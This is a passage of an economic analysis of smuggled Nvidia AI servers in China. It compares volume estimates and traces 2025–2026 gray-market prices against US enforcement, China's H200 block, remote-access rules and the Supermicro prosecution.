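However, sellers may have competed only at the last stage of the trade. Gate of the Era handled about 40% of the sales that the Financial Times estimated, and the other sellers may have depended on a few large sources abroad. Epoch AI could not determine how many of these chips came through the Supermicro scheme that US prosecutors later alleged. If a large share did, supply was elastic only while that route stayed open.

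### Estimates of smuggled volume

The Financial Times figure covers one period and is a minimum. Researchers have estimated the full trade with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, calculate a total, and repeat this many thousands of times. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, as compiled by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
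|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggling. For the main kind, through small traders, it multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells a month (17 to 1,000). The result runs from fewer than 8,000 chips a year to 1.8 million, which is why the final range is so wide. The other kind involves cloud companies that act as fronts, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. CNAS gave a 75% chance that small traders were the only major channel and a 20% chance that both channels were in use. The remaining 5% allowed for the framework being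 wrong.

For 2025, ChinaTalk adapted this approach to include the B200, the H20 ban and newly reported cases. Its median estimate was 240,000 H100-equivalents until news of a single case, the alleged Supermicro scheme, raised it by 30% to 312,000.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity by two routes, on the reasoning that someone has to divert every smuggled chip and someone has to sell it in China. The diversion route has three steps:

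1. Add up the chips in known cases of alleged diversion. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 give about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.
2. Reduce the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia found about 50,000 fewer chips at the company's sites than it had imported, and the model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China.
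3. Scale the result up for undetected diversion, on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light.

This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale route starts with sellers in China:

1. Estimate the number of vendors. For 2024 the range is the same as CNAS's. For 2025 it is 20 to 200, because there was less reporting on vendors and the market could have grown or shrunk.
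2. Multiply by the number of chips each vendor sells, generally 204 to 12,000 a year. For the months of the H20 ban, the model allows annual rates of up to about 40,000, to make room for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.
3. Scale the result up for chips that companies import without using a vendor. The model assumes that about 82% go through vendors and brokers.

This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the estimates from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and got 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

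The two routes roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Three large broker deals from 2024 appear in the evidence for both, and some of the chips in the Financial Times investigation may also be part of the Supermicro case. Averaging separate random draws from each route narrows the combined range because errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. A mistake common to both would not cancel, so the true uncertainty would be greater than that range implies.

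Two former senior officials in the Biden administration gave a much lower estimate of about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China in total, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. One considered this too few to worry about because they would fill only one medium-sized data center. The chips in the Financial Times investigation alone come close to that total, so the officials' figure is either too low or out of date.

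### Matching the premium to the volume

Judging by the medians, the number of smuggled chips rose by about 60% from 2024 to 2025, and their total computing power tripled because many of the new chips were B200s. The premium was 28% to 47% in the large 2024 deals and about 50% in July 2025. If these figures are roughly right, volume grew while the premium hardly changed, so both supply and demand must have grown.

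However, the increase in volume is uncertain, because Epoch AI's ranges for the two years overlap enough to allow for a fall in the number of chips. The estimates also cannot show that the H20 rule increased smuggling, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built an effect of the rule into their models for 2025.

They also give no independent measure of how volume changed from month to month, which a comparison with prices would need. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but it calculated those for 2024 by dividing an annual total according to Nvidia's H100 output in the previous quarter. For 2025, it divided the year into the months before, during and after the H20 ban. Comparing these figures with the fall in the B200 price would mostly test Epoch AI's assumptions.

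Contracts indicate about $1 billion of sales in three months, so weak demand cannot be the reason the premium was only about 50%. Traders could supply a smuggled server for no more than about $150,000 above the US price, including any tax. Enforcement in the spring and summer of 2025 may have raised their costs, but not by enough to prevent a large trade.

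## Prices during the crackdown of early 2026

At the end of 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China. By June 2026 traders were asking more than 8 million. Prices had started rising before March. On March 19, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers. Several reports attributed the increase to the arrest, but Chinese customs also kept out chips that the US government had approved, memory became more expensive, and use of Chinese AI models grew several times over.

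### The B300 price from December to June

Most of the price evidence comes from Reuters and the Financial Times. Four industry sources told Reuters that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan, up from about 4 million in late 2025 (Pan, Mo and Chen, April 30, 2026). In June, several Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price had passed 8 million, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. These figures come from interviews, not from records of completed sales.

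Two of the Reuters sources put the US price at about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April, while the Financial Times puts it at about $400,000. The table shows the premium based on each outlet's US price, using the Reuters figure of $550,000 for June as well as April. It converts yuan at 7.05 to the dollar for late 2025, 6.83 for April and 6.79 for June.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Premium on the Reuters US price | Premium on $400,000 |
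|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $567,000 | 13% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1,025,000 | 86% | 156% |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | over $1,178,000 | over 114% | over 195% |

Based on the Reuters figures, the late-2025 premium was about equal to Chinese VAT. A seller who paid the tax in full would have had about $2,000 left to cover freight, middlemen and the risk of arrest, which is too little to make smuggling a server worthwhile. Some sellers may have avoided the tax, but they would still have kept a markup of only $67,000, less than half the markup traders had charged on a B200 server in July.

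More likely, the people supplying smugglers paid less than $500,000, perhaps because large customers get better prices. Epoch AI assumed in April that smuggled chips could resell at a premium of 50% to 100% over the manufacturer's price. If the US price was $400,000, the late-2025 premium was 42%, much closer to that range and to the 50% premium of the previous summer.

The increase in the premium is more certain than its level. The Chinese price rose by about $610,000 from late 2025 to June. If it included VAT, some $70,000 of the increase was tax, and the rise in the US price accounts for another $50,000. That leaves about $490,000 of extra diversion cost and scarcity rent. The result would be the same if the US price had risen from $350,000 to $400,000 instead of from $500,000 to $550,000.

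### Prices before the arrests

The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the surge directly to the Supermicro arrest and says the effect on supply appeared immediate. The Reuters sources described a more gradual rise, saying prices had climbed since early in the year, then rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. Neither report gives a B300 price from between January and the arrests, so other prices are needed to establish the timing.

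Rents for Nvidia servers already in China were rising by February. Jiang (2026), an analyst at the Chinese brokerage Kaiyuan Securities, reported on March 11 in *重视腾讯云涨价投资机会* ("The investment opportunity in Tencent Cloud's price rise") that rents for H200 servers had risen 25% to 30% by the end of February, to between 60,000 and 66,000 yuan a month. H100 rents were up 15% to 20%. Jiang attributed the increases to growing AI use, Nvidia's limited output and higher hardware costs.

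Cheng (2026) reported in *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates* that on March 18, the day before the arrests, Alibaba Cloud announced price rises of 5% to 34% on AI computing products, including its own Zhenwu 810E chip. The Zhenwu does not have to be smuggled into China, but its price could still have risen because customers were using it in place of scarce Nvidia chips. In that case, the scarcity would also have predated the arrests.

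Rents rose outside China too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly rate for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chinese H100 rents rose 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). A worldwide shortage is therefore enough to explain the rise in China, without any change in smuggling.

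The crackdown may also have begun before March 19. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the case public. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the alleged scheme, a fifth of its median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. If the hold worked, the supply of these servers shrank before anyone was arrested, and enforcement may have caused some of the early price rise.

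The arrests could then have affected prices mainly by frightening other traders. James reports that Taiwan and Malaysia later opened smuggling investigations, which cut off routes that traders had used to re-export servers. Those investigations could explain why prices kept rising after April, but James gives no figures for how many servers had moved through the routes.

### The H200s that never arrived

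In December 2025 President Trump approved exports of the H200 to China, and BIS set the terms in a rule on January 13. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describe the conditions:

- Exports must not materially delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments to China cannot exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users.
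- Sellers must identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and restrict resale.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under these terms. According to DW (2026), the companies had ordered over two million at $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

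The Chinese government restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Fortune's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) reported on January 8 that it had told some technology companies to pause their orders. On January 14 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered customs to block the chips at the border, according to Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). Tang and Tran describe a more selective policy on foreign chips, under which some approvals depended on how many Chinese chips the buyer also purchased.

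For a while a compromise seemed possible. On March 17 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licenses for many Chinese customers and was restarting production of the H200 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China*, 2026). But the US commerce secretary later confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. In mid-June Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) still attributed the lack of sales to the Chinese authorities.

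The quantities were large compared with the gray market. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would have supplied about one and a half times the computing power of all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

The block ended buyers' expectation that they would soon be able to buy H200s legally, but it did not reduce the supply of computing in China, because H200s had not been arriving legally before. In July 2025, sales of smuggled B200s dipped when customers thought they would soon be able to buy the H20 again. Buyers who expected legal H200s in December 2025 had a similar reason to wait, so the year-end price of 4 million yuan may have been unusually low. If it was, part of the rise in early 2026 was a recovery.

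Interest in smuggled H200s picked up soon after the block. A reseller quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China tech's GPU dilemma* (2026) had received several inquiries in two days and put the going price of an eight-GPU server at about 2.3 million yuan. The newspaper said this was roughly 50% above Nvidia's official list price in China, which implies a list price of about $220,000, or $27,500 per chip. That is close to the price DW gives for chips alone. If the list price excludes the rest of the server, the true premium was below 50%.

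Beijing's order also made smuggling H200s riskier, and closer customs checks made supply patchy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026). Chinese officials, who were trying to protect sales of Chinese chips, therefore caused some of the increase in diversion cost in 2026.

### AI use and memory prices

Demand for computing in China grew very quickly in the weeks around the arrests. According to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Pan and colleagues, Chinese models' share of global token use rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. The developers of three of the main Chinese model families, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, reported that usage in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level.

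Demand surged partly because of the popularity of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use far more tokens than chatbots do. Chinese technology companies released several competitors to an agent called OpenClaw between late February and mid-March. Companies serving these users especially wanted the B300 because it produces tokens cheaply. The surge came so close to the arrests that the date of a price rise does not show which of the two caused it.

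Chinese chips could not meet much of this demand. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR inference chip in March, but output was still limited in June, and Huawei's software lagged well behind Nvidia's.

More expensive components directly explain about 8% of the $610,000 rise in the price of a B300 server in China. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that costs had risen for nearly every server component, most steeply for memory. A B300 server sold in the United States contains the same components, and its price rose by only about $50,000.

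Memory may have had a larger indirect effect by making the alternatives more expensive. One trader told the Financial Times that rising component costs had made it harder to move away from Nvidia. Even gaming cards became much more expensive. In Shenzhen, the price of Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card that is legal to export, had risen from just over 3,000 yuan to at least 4,800 by the end of July, according to Liu and Li in *Consumer GPU Prices in China Jump Again as AI Boom Squeezes Supply*.

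The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that the United States restricts, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000 in June, a 160% increase. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, notes that its 96 gigabytes of memory make it attractive to AI startups. Buyers can install it in an ordinary workstation, and smugglers can obtain it without ordering large servers from a company like Supermicro. The B300 rose less than this card, but it should have risen more if the loss of the Supermicro route had been the main cause of rising prices.

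### The A100 as a partial control

Servers built on the A100 cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan ($88,000 at that month's exchange rate) in June 2026. James's figure of $82,000 reflects an older rate. The chip was then about six years old, and many of the A100s in China had probably been there since before the 2022 ban. A server already in China can be resold there without paying a smuggler, so its diversion cost is zero and the increase in its price is nearly all scarcity rent.

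The tripling is probably overstated, because it compares a typical price with the top of a range. The range may also mix the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions. In July the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) described demand for the 40-gigabyte version as low and listed an eight-GPU server at 8,500 yuan a month. Part of the increase may reflect the resale value of the ordinary memory inside these servers. A few A100 systems may still have been entering the country. A Beijing university announced the purchase of a workstation with four A100s on March 16, according to DW, though the machine's origin is unclear.

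With those reservations, the A100 gives a rough idea of how much a general shortage of computing could have added to the price of a B300. A B300 calculates about seven times as fast as an A100 and has 3.6 times as much memory as the 80-gigabyte version. If scarcity added 400,000 yuan to the price of an A100 server, the equivalent increase for a B300 server would be 2.8 million yuan when scaled by speed, or 1.4 million when scaled by memory.

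The B300's price rose by 4 million yuan, of which a general shortage accounts for between about a third and 70% on this calculation. The other 1.2 to 2.6 million yuan, or roughly $180,000 to $380,000, would be tax, higher diversion costs and whatever extra margin sellers could earn on the newest chips. If the price of the typical A100 server rose by less than 400,000 yuan, the shortage accounts for a smaller share.

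However, enforcement can itself cause a general shortage. When fewer B300s reach China, companies that would have bought them bid for A100s instead. The A100 price therefore helps separate scarcity rent from diversion cost, but it cannot separate the effect of American enforcement from the effect of Chinese demand.

### Rents in China catch up with American ones

In 2024, small Chinese cloud companies rented out A100 servers for less than American companies charged. By June 2026, rents in China matched or exceeded those in the United States, according to a Financial Times survey. James describes this as the end of a discount that abundant smuggled chips had made possible. But much of the 2024 discount came from idle data centers, so the change also reflects the loss of spare capacity.

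The survey's finding fits the newest chips best. In April, renting a B300 server in China on a one-year contract cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.76 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 for the slightly less capable B200 in the same month. Chinese rents may include 13% VAT, as SMM's standard A100 rental price does, but the B300 would still have cost up to $4.21 without the tax. For the H100, TrendForce's range of 80,000 to 90,000 yuan a month is equivalent to $2.01 to $2.26 per chip-hour, a little below the American rate of $2.35 in March.

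High rents help explain why buyers paid 7 million yuan for a B300 server. Rented out at 190,000 yuan a month, it would earn back its price in 37 months, before running costs. The smuggled H200 server quoted in January would have taken about as long at February's rents. By this measure, B300 buyers in April were paying a price in line with what the server could earn, provided that rents held, and were not overpaying in a panic.

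Rents also mattered because, according to Pan and colleagues' sources, many large Chinese technology companies avoided keeping Nvidia servers on their own books for fear of US sanctions. If these companies rented instead, their demand still reached the gray market through the firms that bought servers to rent out.

Rents continued to rise through the summer. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) reported on August 6 that the H200 rent had more than doubled since the end of February. Rents for older chips did not rise as fast. The same page lists an H100 server in Zhejiang province at 76,000 yuan a month, slightly below TrendForce's range for April.

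### How much of the rise came from enforcement

US chip rents give a rough upper limit on how much of the price increase was due to the crackdown. They rose 38% between October and March for reasons unrelated to smuggling into China. If the Chinese price of a B300 server had risen by the same proportion, it would have gone from 4 million yuan to about 5.5 million without any new enforcement. The crackdown would then account for at most 2.5 million of the 4 million yuan increase, or around 60%. The true share is probably lower, because the H200 block and the rapid growth of Chinese AI services would have pushed the price above 5.5 million even without the crackdown.

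The share is unlikely to be close to zero, though. Traders with direct knowledge of the market linked the sharpest increases to the prosecution, and the comparison with 2025 supports their account. Demand grew in 2025 too, but traders seem to have responded by bringing in more servers, and the premium stayed around 50%. In 2026 demand grew again and the price doubled, so supply was no longer keeping up. Nvidia's limited output may be part of the reason, but American buyers faced the same limit and paid only about 10% more for a B300 server.

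There may be no more precise way to split the price increase between enforcement and demand, because each strengthens the other's effect. In the invented example from the first section, growing demand and a limit of 500 servers a month each add $250,000 to the Chinese price alone. Together they add $1,125,000, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, because many more buyers compete for half as many servers. Most of that increase would disappear if either cause were removed, so it makes little sense to assign it to one of them.

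It is also unclear how much of the increase traders kept as profit. The A100 shows that scarcity rents rose a great deal, but the $490,000 increase in the B300's markup after tax could still include a substantial rise in smugglers' costs. There is no good estimate of how many servers reached China in these months. In April, Epoch AI suggested only that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might have reduced the flow.

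## Prices after the limits on overseas rental, autumn 2026

The price of a B300 server in China rose from just over 8 million yuan in June 2026 to 20–22 million by the end of November. That month, Chinese companies lost much of their access to Nvidia chips in other countries. Nvidia reportedly told overseas cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and the US government extended its export controls to remote access. Both changes gave Chinese companies a reason to buy smuggled servers instead of renting, but most of the price rise came before either was public.

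### How the rental limits work

Until November, US controls restricted where chips went, but not who used them. A company in Shenzhen could log in to servers in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules, as an investor told AFP in an article carried by China Money Network. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes Megaspeed as a company built on this arrangement, selling computing from data centers across Southeast Asia to Chinese technology giants.

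Nvidia acted first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported the 51% threshold on November 7. The threshold is demanding for a company that depends on Chinese customers. A cloud company that earns $80 million a year from Chinese customers and $20 million from everyone else would have to either cut its Chinese revenue to about $19 million or raise its other revenue to about $83 million. A company that already earns at least 51% of its revenue elsewhere doesn't have to change anything.

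The US rule came a week later and goes further. Its terms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), are these:

- **New chips for data centers.** A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center, in any country, will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
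- **Existing data centers.** Operators that already provide such computing must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, which means by February 17, 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Operators that take on such customers later need a license too.
- **Exception.** The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users.
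- **Five countries.** Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and transfers within them, need a license whoever the final customer is. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data center reaches the threshold when its Chinese customers together use about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. Sites networked to work as one are counted together. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious training cluster, but an operator with a few dozen servers can keep its Chinese customers.

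It is unclear how strictly BIS will apply the rule, because it will consider license applications case by case and appears to have opposed the rule. BIS stated in its own press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

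Nvidia has also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan. The rule names exactly four countries in that region, and a pause while exporters apply for licenses would be a natural response. But the rule exempts shipments to American companies there, so if Nvidia stopped those as well, it went further than the rule required.

### Prices from June to December

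Caijing gives dealers' prices for immediate delivery in Shenzhen in September and on October 10, and Downing gives one for early November. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites the late November prices that the Washington Post collected in Shenzhen and the Post's figure for two months earlier. The table uses an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar from September on.

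| Date | Price in yuan | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| June | over 8 million | over $1.18 million |
| September (Caijing) | over 15 million | over $2.24 million |
| Late September (Post) | | about $2 million |
| October 10 | over 17 million | over $2.54 million |
| Early November | | $2.8 million |
| November 25 | | $3–3.4 million |
| Late November to early December | 20–22 million | $2.99–3.28 million |

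The two September prices differ by about the amount of Chinese VAT. Without the 13% tax, 15 million yuan comes to $1.98 million, so the two would agree if Caijing's sources included the tax and the Post's did not. The prices may also differ because they came from different dealers on different days.

Udinmwen's headline calls the $2.8 million a markup, but Downing treats it as the full price and is almost certainly right. A markup of that size would have put the price at about $3.35 million in early November, near the top of the range that the Post found more than two weeks later.

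### How much the November rule can explain

The price rose by about $1.6 million between June and early November, and by another $200,000 to $600,000 by November 25. At least 73% of the increase therefore came before the rule.

The rule may have contributed little even to the last part of the price increase. If the price was $2 million in late September, it rose by about $130,000 a week until early November. At that rate, it would have reached $3.1 million by November 25 without the rule, well within the range the Post reported. Caijing's October figure implies a slower rise of about $65,000 a week, which would have brought the price to just under $3 million. On these trends, the rule added between nothing and about $430,000, or at most a fifth of the increase since June. Some of the Post's quotes might also predate the rule.

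The calculation could understate the effect, because traders knew that a rule was likely. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* revealed the plan before BIS released it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action for months. A server lasts for years, so a Chinese company that expected to lose its rented chips in the winter had good reason to buy in October. If companies did so, the rule also caused part of the earlier rise.

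For the same reason, the 90-day deadline does not rule out an immediate effect. Chinese customers could keep using rented chips into February, but they had to start looking for replacements before then. Few could expect to replace a large rented cluster quickly through the gray market. One source told Caijing that suppliers who import through what he called regular channels sell in batches of at least 128 servers, and forward contracts took one to three months to deliver even when the seller honored them.

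### Why prices rose before November

The price more than doubled between June and October 10, about four weeks before the first reports of Nvidia's 51% threshold. The best clue to the cause is that in September, servers for immediate delivery were priced 4.7 million yuan (about $700,000) higher than servers for later delivery. Both had to get past the same controls, so the cost of diversion cannot explain the difference. Buyers were paying extra to avoid waiting and the risk that the seller would never deliver.

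That risk was large. The September contract that Caijing saw set a penalty of only 5% for late delivery, and one reseller told Caijing that every B300 server for immediate sale had come from a broken contract. He had not completed any B300 deals himself, so he may have been exaggerating. But if he was even partly right, the spot price came from a small market in servers that sellers had promised to someone else. The original buyers still needed servers, and the contract entitled them to a refund with interest, plus another 30% if the seller had resold the machine. They could use that extra money to outbid other buyers.

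The price for later delivery is less affected by this scramble. It may hardly have changed between early August and September 8, since VAT could account for nearly all of the apparent increase. On August 24, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally exporting high-end servers. The charges had no visible effect on this price over the next two weeks, but that is a short time, and sellers who planned to break their contracts had little reason to price the new risk accurately.

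In early November, Downing described shortages of two substitutes, overseas rentals and export-compliant cards, which would also have sent more customers to the gray market. H200 rents in China had already doubled between February and August, so demand was probably strong enough to push up prices even before overseas capacity tightened.

An increase in American investigators is a less likely cause. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department had moved some of its export-control agents onto the security detail of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Taking agents off smuggling cases did not add to the pressure on traders, though earlier prosecutions may still have deterred them.

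### Falling prices outside China

While prices in Shenzhen rose, the market in the rest of Asia weakened. Three people told CNBC that thousands of B300s, originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers, had gone up for resale. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule and said one seller had cited it as the reason for selling. Data centers in Asia also began looking for American customers for their spare capacity, and rents dipped.

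In November, chips became more expensive in Shenzhen while rents fell in other parts of Asia. This is good evidence that the late November price in China was not just the result of a worldwide shortage, which could not have lowered rents elsewhere. Limits on overseas rental can have both effects, because they keep customers in China from renting chips abroad and so shift demand to chips inside the country. In the spring, by contrast, rents had risen in both China and the United States, so a common cause could explain both increases.

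The rule and Nvidia are probably both responsible. A cloud company that has to reach 51% by raising its other revenue must find new customers quickly, and cutting rents is an obvious way to attract them. The licensing requirement for the five countries also puts pressure on sellers there, since a Malaysian data center, for example, can no longer transfer its servers to another Malaysian company without a license. Companies with an American parent are now the easiest buyers to sell to lawfully.

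Thousands of chips would fill at least 250 servers. If their owners sell to American companies, the surplus disappears and the Chinese price is unaffected. But the servers have lost their intended use and are worth several times as much in Shenzhen, so in the short run the rule may make more of them available for diversion. Over a longer period it should make fewer available, especially if Nvidia's shipments to the region have stopped. The quotes of 20 to 22 million yuan continue into early December with no further jump, but a couple of weeks is too short to tell which effect is stronger.

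### The price gap at the Chinese border

The gap between Chinese and US prices partly reflects differences between the two countries' buyers that have nothing to do with smuggling. Suppose Nvidia's official price for a server is $550,000, but supply is so short that a lawful buyer in Malaysia has to pay $1 million to get one immediately. If the same server sells for $3 million in Shenzhen, the markup over the official price is $2.45 million. The Malaysian buyer also pays $450,000 of that markup to avoid waiting, so only the remaining $2 million comes from the barriers to getting the server into China.

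Changes in the gap between Malaysian and Chinese prices are also more informative. A global shortage raises both prices and leaves the gap roughly the same. The gap shrinks when more servers get through to China. When the November rule creates a surplus in Malaysia, the gap grows by the amount that Malaysian prices fall, which a comparison with a fixed US list price misses.

The transit country has to be one where the buyer can lawfully own the chip. Hong Kong doesn't qualify, because a server there has already been diverted. Moving an H100 server from Hong Kong to the mainland added little to its price in 2024, and a deal that Caijing followed in September 2026 suggests that this step was still fairly easy. A Shenzhen company wanted four restricted AMD servers from a Hong Kong warehouse. The two sides disagreed over whether the seller would cover 10% or the full 13% of import tax, and then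 the bank transfer was held up. A trading company took over the deal, including the customs declaration and transport. The obstacles were tax and foreign exchange, and export controls had little effect on the deal.

A price from a lawful market such as Malaysia or Singapore is much harder to find. Megaspeed's import figures are little help, because they include chips that are older and cheaper than the B300. Caijing interviewed a courier who said he had brought one B300 server to China from Japan in March and another in April. He had been told they were worth 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each, about one-hundredth of their value in Shenzhen, so his account gives no usable purchase price either. He had expected to earn only about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) per machine, which shows how cheap the transport itself can be.

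A rough guess at the transit price is enough to estimate a minimum gap. Suppose a lawful buyer in Southeast Asia paid $400,000 to $1 million for a B300 server in late November. Shenzhen sellers asked $3 million to $3.4 million, of which VAT could account for $345,000 to $391,000. That would leave a gap of $1.65 million to $2.6 million per server. The lower figure is still about 20 times the $83,000 markup of the Hong Kong broker who sold H100 servers in 2024. The gap includes both diversion cost and scarcity rent, and the estimate assumes that buyers pay what Shenzhen sellers ask.

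### How far to trust the Shenzhen quotes

Joshua Yang of the Post visited Huaqiangbei, the electronics district where Reuters had priced A100s three years earlier. Vendors there offered B300 servers, and one said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. But the Post could not authenticate the hardware, and sellers wanted a deposit before going further. An asking price under these conditions is only what a seller hopes to get, and the server may not exist.

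According to Caijing, a reseller heard in August that the owner of some B300 servers was staying at a hotel in Shenzhen. He went there and found 40 or 50 people filling the lobby and the street outside, all middlemen like himself. If each one advertised the same few servers at his own price, a reporter could easily have mistaken them for dozens of independent sellers.

Some of the apparent demand was also fake. One supposed buyer sent the reseller a forged bank record when asked to prove that he had money. Another claimed to represent a local fire protection association and stopped replying when asked for proof. Owners who receive many such inquiries may overestimate how much real buyers will pay.

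None of this shows whether quotes are too high or too low. Honest sellers often ask for more than they expect to get, while fraudsters who only want the deposit do better by quoting a low price. Dealers' quotes in April ranged from 5.5 to 7 million yuan. The increase since then is far larger than that range, and Caijing, Downing and the Post all found it, so it is more reliable than any single price. However, all three could have got their prices from the same few middlemen.

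### Which US price to use

Published US prices for a B300 server vary even more than the Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Post that a server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, which fits Caijing's factory price of about $550,000. Other published prices range from $770,000 to $1.2 million. The table compares each with the Post's Shenzhen quotes.

| US price | Premium at $3 million | Premium at $3.4 million | Markup |
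|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 500% | 580% | $2.5–2.9 million |
| $600,000 | 400% | 467% | $2.4–2.8 million |
| $770,000 | 290% | 342% | $2.2–2.6 million |
| $1.2 million | 150% | 183% | $1.8–2.2 million |

The premium is between 150% and 580%, depending mostly on which US price is used, since the Shenzhen quotes differ by only 13%. The markup in dollars varies less, with its highest value 1.6 times its lowest, compared with nearly four times for the premium. The dollar markup is therefore the better figure to follow when the reference price is in dispute.

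The prices may be for different kinds of purchase. A large customer with a place in Nvidia's queue can pay close to the factory price, while a small one that needs a server this week has to go to a reseller. Memory, networking equipment and support contracts also affect the price. The Shenzhen quotes were for servers that sellers claimed to have in stock, so the fairest comparison is with an American price for immediate delivery. If the higher US figures are for immediate delivery, the lower premiums in the table are more accurate. The $550,000 factory price is a better comparison for the September contract, which involved a wait of several weeks.

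Changing the reference price partway through would also distort the trend. At a constant US price of $550,000, the premium rose from about 114% in June to between 445% and 518% in late November. Someone who used $550,000 for June and $1.2 million for November would find a rise to only 150–183%, and might conclude that little had changed. That would be correct only if the US price had more than doubled in five months. Even against $1.2 million, Shenzhen sellers were asking for a higher premium than traders had charged on H100 servers in 2024 or B200 servers in 2025.

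## The Supermicro prosecution and the cost of diversion

Court cases can help show how much of a server's $3 million price in Shenzhen went toward getting it there, and who kept the rest. The price alone doesn't reveal this, but investigators obtain defendants' messages and bank records. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal cases and eleven defendants since November 2025. The Supermicro case is the largest by far, but the smaller ones give more detail about payments.

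### The Supermicro case

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Three people connected with Supermicro allegedly directed the purchases: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor and broker. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million went on to China. The defendants allegedly hid the diversion with false records and decoy equipment.

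The $2.5 billion figure covers the servers the intermediary bought, some of which may never have reached China. The indictment alleges that most did, and Epoch AI models the share as anywhere from half to all.

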